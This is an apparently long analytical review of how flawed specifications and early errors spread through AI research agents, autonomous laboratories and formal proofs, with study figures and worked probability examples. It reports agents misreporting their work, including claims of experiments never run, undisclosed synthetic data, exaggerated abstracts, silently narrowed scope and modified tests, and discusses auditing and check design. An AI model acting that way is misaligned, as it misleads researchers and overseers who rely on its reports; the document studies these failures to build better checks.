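The 68% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a single unused result is enough to count a transcript, which makes long transcripts more likely to be counted. If an agent ignored 5% of its results at random, a transcript with 20 results would have a 64% chance of being counted. The labelling rules also count every tool reply as evidence, including routine confirmations that need no response. This may be why the rate was higher in the procedural tasks (82%) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

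The 26% is a share of all transcripts, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and it had nothing to revise. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, as Science News presents it. The unresolved contradictions are better evidence of a problem. In one, an agent proposed a molecular structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway.

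Most of this evidence comes from simulated or recorded experiments. The ion-identification task calculated the agent's observations from the solution's chemistry, and the structure task used a curated set of spectra. The live instrument in the study was an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe, and the researchers class its tasks as procedural. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would revise a hypothesis when measurements from real equipment contradict it. Real measurements are noisier, which makes it easier for an agent to dismiss a result but also gives it more reason to repeat the measurement.

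The researchers gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps raised the success rate in procedural tasks, but in the ion and structure tasks agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution.

### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

A cleaner test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence? (2026)* does this with existing data-analysis tasks. The researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer in one version of each task, reversed it in another, and made only harmless changes, such as shuffling the cells and genes, in a third. Answers stayed the same 98% of the time after the harmless changes, so any larger shift in the other versions would reflect the change in evidence.

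With the evidence removed, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that something was missing but often gave the original answer anyway, and they often kept it even when the evidence was reversed. The Claude results cover only 18 tasks from one benchmark and four from another, with three runs of each, so the percentages are rough. But unlike the transcript counts, they come from cases where the evidence should have changed the answer.

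An agent may be less likely to revise a hypothesis if it starts out confident in it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists (2026)* introduces a protocol in which an agent states how strongly it believes each hypothesis and has to tie every change of belief to a piece of evidence. Across three tasks, every hypothesis that started with a belief above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been right to be confident in those cases. Finding out would require giving it false hypotheses that it initially finds convincing.

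### Rejecting a false premise, then defending a false explanation

In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) planted a false premise in a task that asked agents to tell muons from electrons in a simulated detector buried in ice. Both particles produce flashes of light, and the agents had to find a difference in when the photons arrive. A good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one, which is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons at 10 metres from the detector.

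Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, five with each of four prompts. One prompt wrongly stated that electrons should have the larger share of early photons. In all five attempts with that prompt, the model rejected the statement because its data showed the opposite. But the prompt also told the model to calculate that share, so it could hardly have missed the evidence.

Five agents received an open-ended prompt that contained no false premise and named no measure. Three of them still arrived at the same false idea, that electrons concentrate more of their light at the start than muons do. They defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's duration, which gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at 10 metres.

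The difference came from defining the window as the first quarter of each event's duration. An electron event produces about eight times as many photons as an event from the other particle, so it is more likely to include a very late one. If a late photon stretches an event from 20 to 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter grows from 5 to 25 nanoseconds and includes many more photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappeared. None of the three agents tried a fixed window, although they already had the data to do so and the result would have contradicted their explanation.

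Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism." The reported result holds where the agent tested it, but the explanation is false or the agent extends it too far. This occurred in 4 of the 20 Claude attempts and in 3 of 8 attempts by two Gemini models. The faulty explanation remained in all seven final reports.

In the fourth Claude case, the agent correctly rejected the planted premise but then recommended the overall spread of arrival times as the best measure, arguing that a muon's geometry alone spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds. But its own table showed a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. An agent can therefore pass a test of whether it rejects false premises from others and still fail to check a premise of its own.

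The choice of measurement mattered even when agents followed a more structured plan. A third prompt required them to challenge their conclusions before reporting. None of the five Claude agents that received it gave a faulty explanation, but both Gemini models did. Four of the Claude agents still discarded the measure that would have worked, because they tried only time windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which blurred the difference between the particles.

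The sample is small, one person classified the attempts, and the physics is simulated. The seven cases show that the failure occurs, but not how common it is.

### What autonomous laboratories report

Developers of newer laboratory systems still expect experts to check the work. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. The system checks its own work for errors but still needs an expert. *AutoXRD* (2026) presents its X-ray analysis agent as a decision-support tool, not a replacement for expert review.

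Automated X-ray analysis is now quite accurate on simple samples. *MatDiffract (2026)* ranked the right compound first for 91.3% of 875 measured patterns. Each pattern came from a single compound, but many of the A-Lab's samples were mixtures. MatDiffract also takes its reference structures from a database of calculated compounds. If that database lists them as ordered, as such databases generally do, the software could repeat the A-Lab's mistake.

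None of these reports measures how many physical runs a laboratory wastes on false premises, or how often it catches one before the robots start. The A-Lab's figures come closest. Only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their target, but most of the failures had ordinary chemical causes, such as slow reactions. Over 1.5 years and 2,455 samples, it recorded an exception rate of about 3.9%, which covered mechanical and communication faults, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The 11 runs on BaGdCrFeO₆ would not count as exceptions if the equipment worked properly.

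## How does one undetected flaw affect later steps and later studies?

A flawed premise needs to be introduced only once to affect every later step that relies on it. For example, a wrong entry in a database of target materials can spoil every experiment aimed at that material, even if the robot running them works perfectly. A fault in an individual step, such as a robot arm dropping a sample, spoils only one experiment, though such faults become more likely as a pipeline gets longer. Making each step more reliable does not remove the shared error caused by a flawed premise.

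### Better steps, same premise

Suppose a pipeline has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Careful engineering that raises each step's success rate to 99.9% would raise the whole run's to 90%.

It doesn't help a run that starts from a flawed specification. Suppose one specification in ten is flawed and no step notices:

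| Success rate of each step | Runs with no execution error | Runs with no execution error and a sound specification | Share of failed runs with a flawed specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 33% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

As agents make fewer mistakes of their own, flawed specifications account for more of the failures that remain.

Suppose a flaw enters at the first of ten steps, and each of the nine later steps independently has a 20% chance of detecting it. The flaw then survives to the end with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. But most steps don't check for it. A fitting step compares its curve with the data it received, and a writing step compares its sentences with the fit. If only two of the nine steps compare the work with anything outside the specification, such as a published value or the requester's own records, the flaw survives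 with probability 0.8², or 64%.

The 13% figure also depends on the steps being independent, which is doubtful even if all nine include a check, because some flaws are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and each step has a 40% chance of detecting an obvious flaw and no chance of detecting a subtle one. The average detection rate per step is still 20%, but about 50% of flaws now survive all nine steps, and nearly all of the survivors are subtle. Using similar models at every step makes this worse, because they tend to miss the same flaws. In the factory simulations, two Claude models doubled a demand that had already doubled, and did so in all nine attempts.

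The same numbers determine how reassuring it is when a run finishes without a warning. Suppose again that one specification in ten is flawed, and that no step raises false alarms:

| Later steps that could notice the flaw | Chance that a flaw survives | Chance that a run without warnings has a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine, independent | 13% | 1.5% |
| Nine, but half of all flaws are invisible to them | 50% | 5.3% |
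| Two, independent | 64% | 6.6% |
| None | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the chance of a flaw stays at 10%, the same as before the run, even when nine steps agree perfectly.

### Checks that share the error

An agent can create this problem for itself by basing a check on the thing being checked. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7. The program that launched the runs included these families only at setting 7, so the four runs at setting 6 never started. Fable 5 then wrote a completeness checker that took its list of expected runs from the same program. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

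This checker would have been useful against ordinary execution errors. If one of the 41 runs had crashed, the checker would have reported the missing output. But it could not detect a run that was missing from the list. Comparing the outputs with the original plan would have exposed the gap.

Repeating a calculation can fail in a similar way. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that simulated a chemical reaction in which an electron and a proton both move. To test for convergence, the agent repeated the simulation with finer settings to see whether the answer stopped changing. Several changes of setting gave nearly identical answers, which normally indicates that the settings are fine enough. But the agent had not checked that the settings affected the calculation. If the program didn't use them, every run would agree, however inaccurate the answer was.

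Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, trace another shared error to an incomplete fix. Qwen3.7-Max was comparing the accuracy of Aurora, an AI weather model, with that of a conventional forecast. Its formula for the average error crashed because two arrays had incompatible shapes. The agent fixed the crash, but the formula still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This made every root mean square error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The agent reported an error of 37.9 metres for Aurora's five-day forecast of the height of a pressure level, when the correct figure was about 26.9.

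The repair stopped the original crash but introduced a flaw that produced no warning. The formula inflated the errors of both forecasts by the same factor, so the comparison between them still came out right. The ratios, percentages and rankings all looked sensible, and the agent found nothing wrong when it reviewed its work. A later study that used only the ranking would be unaffected, but one that used the figure of 37.9 metres would carry over an error of 41%.

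A model that reviews its own paper can even endorse the mistake. In another run from the same study, MiniMax-M3 calculated an experiment's statistical power, the chance that it would detect a real effect. The formula counted one factor twice and gave 23% instead of the roughly 8–14% given by the standard method. The model's review called this calculation the paper's strongest contribution and instead criticized a point the paper had already qualified.

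### What went wrong in 800 research runs

Both of these runs come from AutoResearchEval, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on published papers. In 70 tasks, the agent learns what a field believed and what remained unexplained, and must choose how to investigate. The other 30 give it an explicit score to improve. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of a model and its agent software on every task. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps and covered planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and review.

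An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 then read each run's code, logs, data and report, and sorted the failures it found into 45 patterns. These are the patterns most relevant to how an error spreads:

| Pattern | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent found a severe flaw in its work and did not fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
| The report exaggerated its findings and buried negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
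| The report omitted a critical limitation | 498 | 62.2% |
| The agent acknowledged contrary evidence but ignored it in its conclusion | 486 | 60.8% |
| An early error spread through later stages | 190 | 23.8% |
| The agent drifted away from the original goal | 62 | 7.8% |

The 23.8% is the most direct figure on propagation, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no early error to spread. The chance that an early error spreads could be much higher. To calculate it, the researchers would also have to count the runs in which an agent made an early error and recovered. The written definition refers to minor errors that compound into total failure, but the weather run counts as an example even though its main comparison survived.

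Drift was less common. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max simulated how people and AI might process archives together and got a usable result. It then rejected its measure of success as flawed and built a second simulation around a new one. The second simulation was too slow, and the agent was still simplifying it when the run ended. Each decision was defensible, and revising a bad measure is often good science, but the agent gave no answer after discarding a result it could have delivered.

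Small slips and unrepaired flaws seem to be different problems. Errors spread in 14 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs and 36 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Yet the two models left a severe flaw uncorrected about equally often, in 84 and 87 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash left one uncorrected in only 60 runs, but it may have left fewer known flaws because it found fewer. The judge rated its self-reviews as superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8.

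### How far to trust those rates

The percentages are best treated as rough. The judge was instructed to list 25 to 40 distinct problems in a typical run. A program rejected reports that listed too few and required at least five more on the next attempt. This quota encourages the judge to count doubtful cases. The judge agreed with human experts on 92% of labels in a sample of 50 runs, which is encouraging, but the experts used the same rubric.

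Some of the supposed failures may also come from underspecified tasks. In one example, the judge faulted Claude Sonnet 5 for measuring differences in technology adoption between firms of different sizes, because the source paper had measured a prediction error. The agent received the paper's background and open question but not its method or results. It may have chosen a reasonable reading of the question and lost credit because that reading differed from the paper's.

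The 82.5% figure needs careful interpretation because the prompt may have contributed to it. Fei and colleagues conclude that current models lack the ability to check their work, revise it when it fails and question the path they took. They attribute this to the models because the same patterns occurred in all eight combinations. But their published prompt ends with an instruction to reread the paper as a sceptical reviewer, append a review and name the weakest point in the argument. It includes no instruction to revise the paper afterwards, and some agents will stop once they have followed the last instruction. Leaving a bold conclusion unchanged was still a failure, because the prompt does include an instruction to hedge a conclusion when the evidence is weak.

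In one run, an agent forecast how much heating and cooling buildings would need and reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, while the agent itself noted that such networks usually explain more than 60%. The agent wrote in its review that the comparison was uninterpretable, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. A later reader would therefore see the main result without the warning, as in the beam replies marked "solved".

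### Carrying on down the wrong path

Lee and colleagues tested newer agents on research that nobody had done yet. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The task description stated all these conditions. Nine agents wrote a paper on each follow-up, with no time limit and up to five rounds of further work.

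None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty part of the test. In 90, the paper did not match its code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. These agents had sound specifications, so the errors came from the agents. But anyone who builds on one of those 68 papers would wrongly assume that the experiment had already been run.

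The newest models did much better on honesty. GPT-6-Astra passed that part of the test on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Opus 4.8, passed on none. A single mismatch on any item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own papers.

To find out why the papers fell short, the researchers read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work, as Fable 5 was with its list of 41 runs. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but only wrote down the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. These counts include every run in which the behaviour appeared at least once, so they don't measure how often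 an agent checks its work well.

Silently reducing the scope of a problem is more dangerous than reporting a shortfall, because the next step then treats the answer to an easier question as the answer to the original one. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one in one test but lost to it when fitted to the full data set, and also did worse on three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent reported these results and wrote the paper around them. It had failed the scientist's brief, but a later study could safely use its negative result.

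Zhang and colleagues describe how an early error in an analysis spreads to later steps. Their benchmark has 98 tasks from laboratory science, and the best of 13 agents averaged 57 points out of 100. One task concerns ultracompact X-ray binaries, pairs of stars in which one draws matter from the other. The agent had to group the records into continuous periods of activity and then predict how incomplete histories would continue. Its grouping rule split continuous periods into pieces, and each false break added an end and a restart that never happened. The error carried into the times at which the stars separated and came back into contact, then into the prediction model's training labels, and finally into the predictions. A better prediction model would not have fixed the error, because it would have learned from the same false breaks.

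In crystallography, an agent has to identify a crystal's symmetry before it can refine the positions of the atoms. If the symmetry is wrong, the structure may make no chemical sense or fit the data poorly. Either problem should lead the agent to reconsider the symmetry. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents often continue to refine the invalid model instead, because the code runs and produces files.

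Another of their tasks was ill-posed. An agent had to measure proteins from human and microbial cells and compare groups of patients, but it found that the raw mass-spectrometry files needed to measure how much of each protein the samples contained were unavailable. It built a simulated analysis from a list of protein sequences and some descriptive tables. Any difference between patient groups in that analysis would come from the simulation, but a later step that received only the table of results could treat it as a medical finding.

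Agents sometimes correct an early mistake. While measuring particles in a microscope image, one agent noticed that its software was splitting long particles into pieces, and it adjusted the method. A mistake at that stage distorts everything that follows. For example, if an agent reads the image's scale bar as 10% too large, every diameter will be 10% too large and the number of particles per unit area will be 17% too low. Zhang and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate types of failure, so we can't tell from them how often agents correct early mistakes.

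### When the plan itself is impossible

The clearest example of a flawed specification passing between agents comes from a small study with older models. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine learning ideas from a first sketch to a finished paper, and three of the four attempts failed. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revision and outline, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. The agents communicated through files in a shared folder.

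One attempt was to combine a model that learns to predict its surroundings with a method that searches through possible future actions. Experts had raised concerns about how much computing this would take, but neither the hypotheses nor the plan addressed them. The recommended approach could not feasibly run within the limit of six hours on one graphics processor, and the coding agent was given the task without being warned of this.

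When the run hit its time limits with only 1% of the training done, the agent treated the slowness as a bug. It rewrote the program around a simpler, more familiar method and described the change as more efficient. The change was meant as a repair, but it removed the combination that the experiment was supposed to test. A warning existed before the plan was made, but it never reached the agent that needed it.

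The plan for a second attempt was contradictory because it called for training on a fixed set of recorded images but was meant to build on Dreamer, a system that learns by acting and collecting new experience. The coding agent then made an error in implementing Dreamer and kept simplifying the program instead of looking for the cause. Either problem could have prevented a fair test of the idea.

The agent that evaluated the experiments often failed to notice such problems. Trehan and Chopra attributed this partly to its tendency to read summary reports written during the experiments instead of the raw logs, which led it to adopt their optimistic account. In one case, the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison meaningless. Even the successful attempt produced degenerate output that no agent flagged before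 a person intervened. A conference for AI-written research later accepted the resulting paper.

Four attempts are too few to establish how common these failures are, and people stopped most of the failed experiments, so nobody knows how far the errors would have spread. The larger studies, by Fei, Lee, Zhang and their colleagues, examined errors that arose during the work. None of these teams planted a known flaw in a specification and followed it through to the final paper, which would be necessary to replace the invented 20% in the detection example with a measured rate.

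### From one study to the next

When a pipeline takes a wrong result from an earlier paper, that result becomes part of its specification. An execution error in one project therefore becomes a flawed premise in the next, which can reach a wrong conclusion even if every step is carried out correctly.

The best-known human precedent comes from crystallography. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published structures of two proteins, MsbA and EmrE, that carry molecules across bacterial membranes. An in-house program reversed the sign of small differences between paired X-ray measurements. Crystallographers use those differences to tell a structure from its mirror image, so the group's models had the wrong handedness. In their 2006 retraction in *Science*, Chang and colleagues explained that they had used the same program to process the data for every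 affected structure. The group had to retract five papers.

A new MsbA structure from the same laboratory could not expose the error in the old one, because the program reversed the sign every time. The conflicting evidence came from researchers in Switzerland, who published a structure of a related protein, Sav1866, that did not match.

A smaller case has already occurred in AI-written mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI posted an internal model's work on 372 mathematical problems, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating one outdated citation. Alex Townsend,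 a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the cascade was unsurprising and that more errors would probably emerge.

Chang's papers shared a tool, while OpenAI's manuscripts shared a result, and this difference affects how easily anyone can find the error and the work it affects. A reader can find a wrong sign in a written proof and see which other proofs cite the result. Readers of Chang's papers saw the structures but not the program. This may partly explain why the OpenAI error lasted a day and Chang's lasted about five years, although the OpenAI release also attracted unusual attention. The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) reflect only what came to light in a single day.

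Both cases show how far one error can spread through reuse, although neither began with an ill-posed problem. Suppose three later studies rely on each flawed result, each study has a 20% chance of noticing the flaw, and any study that misses it reaches a wrong conclusion. On average, the flaw passes to 2.4 studies in the first round, 5.8 in the second and 13.8 in the third, a total of 22. The number of new flawed studies per round stops growing only if each study has at least a two-in-three chance of noticing the flaw. Human researchers might take years to complete three rounds, but automated laboratories connected through a server like *AgentRxiv* could complete them much faster.

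Withdrawing the original paper stops the flaw from spreading only if later pipelines recorded where their inputs came from. An agent that kept a number from the paper but not its source cannot detect that the withdrawal affects its work.

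## Which automatic checks can detect that the wrong question was answered?

Recording where each number came from would let a pipeline find the results that a withdrawn paper affects. It would not show whether those results answered the right question. Automatic checks can address three different matters:

- whether the work ran, for example whether a program finished or a proof compiled;
- whether the work meets the specification, using the data, values and method requested;
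- whether the specification is right, meaning that it describes what the requester needs.

An automatic check can confirm that a simulation finished, and another can confirm that its inputs match the specification. Both pass when the specification gives the gas vessel's volume as 10 litres but the vessel actually holds 1.0 litre.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
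| Completed run or compiled proof | The work ran | Whether it was the requested work |
| Range and conservation checks | The results obey chosen limits | Wrong inputs that also obey them |
| Comparison of inputs with the request | The work meets the specification | Mistakes in the request |
| Recorded data origins | Each number has a known source | Mistakes in the source |
| Audit of logs and code | The report matches the work | Mistakes that the report and the work share |
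| Comparison with an independent reference | The specification may be wrong | Mistakes that the reference shares |

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mathematics is the clearest case because its check on the work is so strong. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an agent writes a formal statement and a proof, and a program checks that every step follows. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this checks the proof against the formal statement but does not establish that the statement captures the informal problem.

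Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians, gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will compile. An agent told to prove it would fail, and someone might investigate why. An agent told to prove or disprove it would immediately return a valid proof of its negation, which would appear to refute one of the most famous theorems in mathematics.

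Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to notice. Suppose the formal version covered only positive numbers and exponents divisible by 4. It would follow from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved. The proof would compile but omit the famous part of the theorem. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the formal statement is true, but no evidence that it is as strong as the original theorem.

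This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, the list of basic building blocks from which all finite groups are made. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of it. The file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the statement means. Xena knows of nobody who has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for some errors. If one definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof's existence doesn't rule out that error.

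Sometimes a paper's formal proof file proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, but a pipeline that stored only "Lean check passed" beside each paper would wrongly mark these main theorems as verified.

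### Fifty correct answers to unintended questions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a correct solution addresses the wrong problem. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to give 200 of them a definite grade.

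| Outcome | Solutions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 (79%) answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions but accepted all 50 of these.

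Most of the misreadings involved technical terms with more than one valid meaning. "Convolution", for example, can be additive or Dirichlet. The researchers had not given Aletheia the conventions explained on the database's website, so it often chose a meaning the problem did not intend. Other problems were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing, which made them too easy. Many of the 50 were therefore underspecified tasks, and including the conventions in the prompt might have prevented them.

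Problem 75 is more troubling because a program that compared the database with its source would have found no discrepancy. The database entry was an accurate copy of a problem in a paper by Erdős. Aletheia correctly solved this non-trivial problem, but outside experts then recognised that Erdős had misstated it in the paper.

Unintended versions of problems are often trivial, so they are over-represented among the problems an agent solves, and the 79% is therefore not a general rate of misreading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems have a flaw that makes them easy, and an agent solves 90% of those but only 5% of the other 900. It returns 90 correct answers to flawed problems and 45 to sound ones, so two-thirds of its verified answers address the wrong question, although only a tenth of the problems were flawed. A stronger agent would lower that share by solving more of the sound problems. Any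 pipeline that attempts many problems and keeps the successes will have this selection effect.

An agent may answer a question quickly once somebody clarifies it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI solved one reading of a vaguely worded problem. Forum participants then worked out which version Erdős had probably intended, and a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version. This produced the first recognised autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem with no known precedent in the literature. Disputes over formal statements have continued since, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records one about whether a result's formal version captures the informal one.

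### Range and conservation checks

Simulations have no equivalent of a proof checker, but ordinary code can test whether pressures stay positive, mass is conserved and the flow has settled. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system in which a language model sets up fluid simulations and fixed code decides whether to accept them, using a separate list of checks for each type of flow. A single check is not enough. In one simulation of turbulent flow around a cube, the solver finished and the average drag settled while the sideways forces were still growing.

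The researchers tested the arrangement on 36 recorded simulation states, using the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Eighteen came from an accepted run with one diagnostic altered, for instance to record that the solver had not completed. In 13 of these, the model's input included the altered value. Without the check results, the model accepted 12 of the 13 in all three repeats, usually because the run had reached its target time. When the checks determined acceptance, the system accepted none.

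The language model contributed little to those verdicts, since a fixed rule without any model reached the same ones. The code did not have to overrule the model, which also accepted none of the faults when it received the check results and made the final decision. The two set-ups used different prompts, so the improvement may not come entirely from the check results. A stronger model might also do better without them.

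The checks can raise false alarms when their own code is wrong. In one session, the system treated a routine start-up message as a fatal error and stopped a healthy run.

All of the planted faults are problems with a run, and none involves a mistaken request. One session comes closer to testing the specification. A user asked whether a result depended on the fineness of the mesh, the grid on which the solver calculates the flow. The model refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells, both versions passed their checks, and the model proposed accepting the result. But the question was incomplete, because nobody had defined how much the answer could change between meshes and still count as stable. The code therefore correctly blocked acceptance, and the session ended as inconclusive.

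Taverniers and colleagues separate the checks further in their carbon dioxide simulations, testing an input file's structure, physical plausibility and agreement with the request before testing the results. All 20 input files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote with the help of documentation and worked examples had a valid structure, but none led to an accepted simulation, because the initial conditions or well settings did not meet the request. When ordinary code calculated those quantities instead, all 20 attempts passed.

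In another test, the researchers switched off the input checks and planted seven defects, one at a time. The simulator or the physics checks stopped five. A negative rock density and a sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock beneath it both passed. The permeability is an ordinary value in the wrong layer, so only a layer-by-layer comparison with the request can detect the error. The researchers' automatic comparison is much looser and passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one.

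The physics checks also caught all 15 violations in a direct test and raised no false alarm on the unmodified case. However, the researchers fed the bad values straight to functions written to detect them, so the test shows that the functions work but not that they cover the mistakes an agent is likely to make.

### Tracing every number to its origin

Range checks rarely catch a plausible number that an agent has invented. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, cites an experiment in which seven models were given tasks with empty or insufficient data and told not to report failure. They produced synthetic data in 57.1% of runs and failed to disclose it in 20.6%. Allowing them to report failure cut undisclosed synthetic data to 3.2%, although synthetic data still appeared in 55.6% of runs.

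Zhou's pipeline, which analyses X-ray telescope observations, rejects any report containing a number without an accepted source. Each number must appear in the request or in the recorded output of an approved tool, or the report must say where it appears in a cited paper. Output from synthetic data does not count, nor does anything calculated from it. The same rule would stop an agent from presenting a simulated patient comparison as a measurement.

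Checking the origin of each number would not stop a mistake in the specification, because the check accepts the request itself as an origin. The impossible 5 bar in the gas example would therefore pass. The pipeline also does not confirm that a cited paper contains the number, since text extracted from PDF files is unreliable.

Comparing results with published values can reveal discrepancies that the record of origins misses. The pipeline reproduced earlier measurements of the polarisation of X-rays from the black hole system Cygnus X-1 and compared 14 quantities with the published values. All 14 agreed within three standard errors, but all ten that describe the strength of the polarisation were lower than the published values, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. Every number had a valid origin, so checking origins alone would not have revealed this pattern. The pipeline reported the offset but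 did not find its cause. A companion study traced the offset to the way the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

A statement still needs to be checked even when it is linked to its source. Another system, Kosmos, links each statement in its reports to a source, but Zhou notes that independent scientists judged only 79.4% of 102 statements in those reports to be accurate.

Agents may also interfere with a check or satisfy it at the expense of the task, so Zhou keeps the code for the checks where the agents cannot reach it. Zhou cites a software experiment with ill-posed tasks, in which the tests contradicted the task description and a correct solution would fail them. The strongest model still passed in 54% of these tasks, for example by modifying the tests. Passing was therefore a sign that the agent had departed from the description.

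### Auditing the work behind the paper

A finished paper may give no sign that an agent changed the task. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two older systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented pattern-recognition task. They flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a perfect solution should have scored only about 80% or 70%.

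Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. In these runs, the system had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. An upper limit on the score would have flagged all four, but it would have missed an Agent Laboratory run that also generated its own data and reported a believable 66%. The paper from that run did not mention the substitution, so a reader would have needed the code or the logs to find it.

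Logs also record the results an agent chose not to report. Researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and rigged the test scores so that the worst candidate in training and validation did best on the test. The system selected that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none when the scores were not rigged. Readers can't see this choice in a paper that presents only the selected experiment.

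Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four faults: convenient choices of test data, leaks from test data into training, misuse of metrics and selective reporting. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which contained it. When given only the paper, the model detected 47% of the faults and raised false alarms on 44.3% of the sound projects, so its verdicts were close to random. When also given the logs and code, it detected 78.3% and raised false alarms on 30%.

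Newer models do much better on a somewhat different task. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step in an organised record that separate audit agents can search. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and did the same for two other systems.

Each auditor's F1 score combines the share of altered claims it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. Given DiscoveryAgent's record, an auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965, or fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims. Given only the report, it scored 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have missed most of the alterations.

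The organisation of the record also mattered, as auditors did worse with the records of the other two systems. One altered claim gave a data set's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary in that system's record pointed to another file that held the true value.

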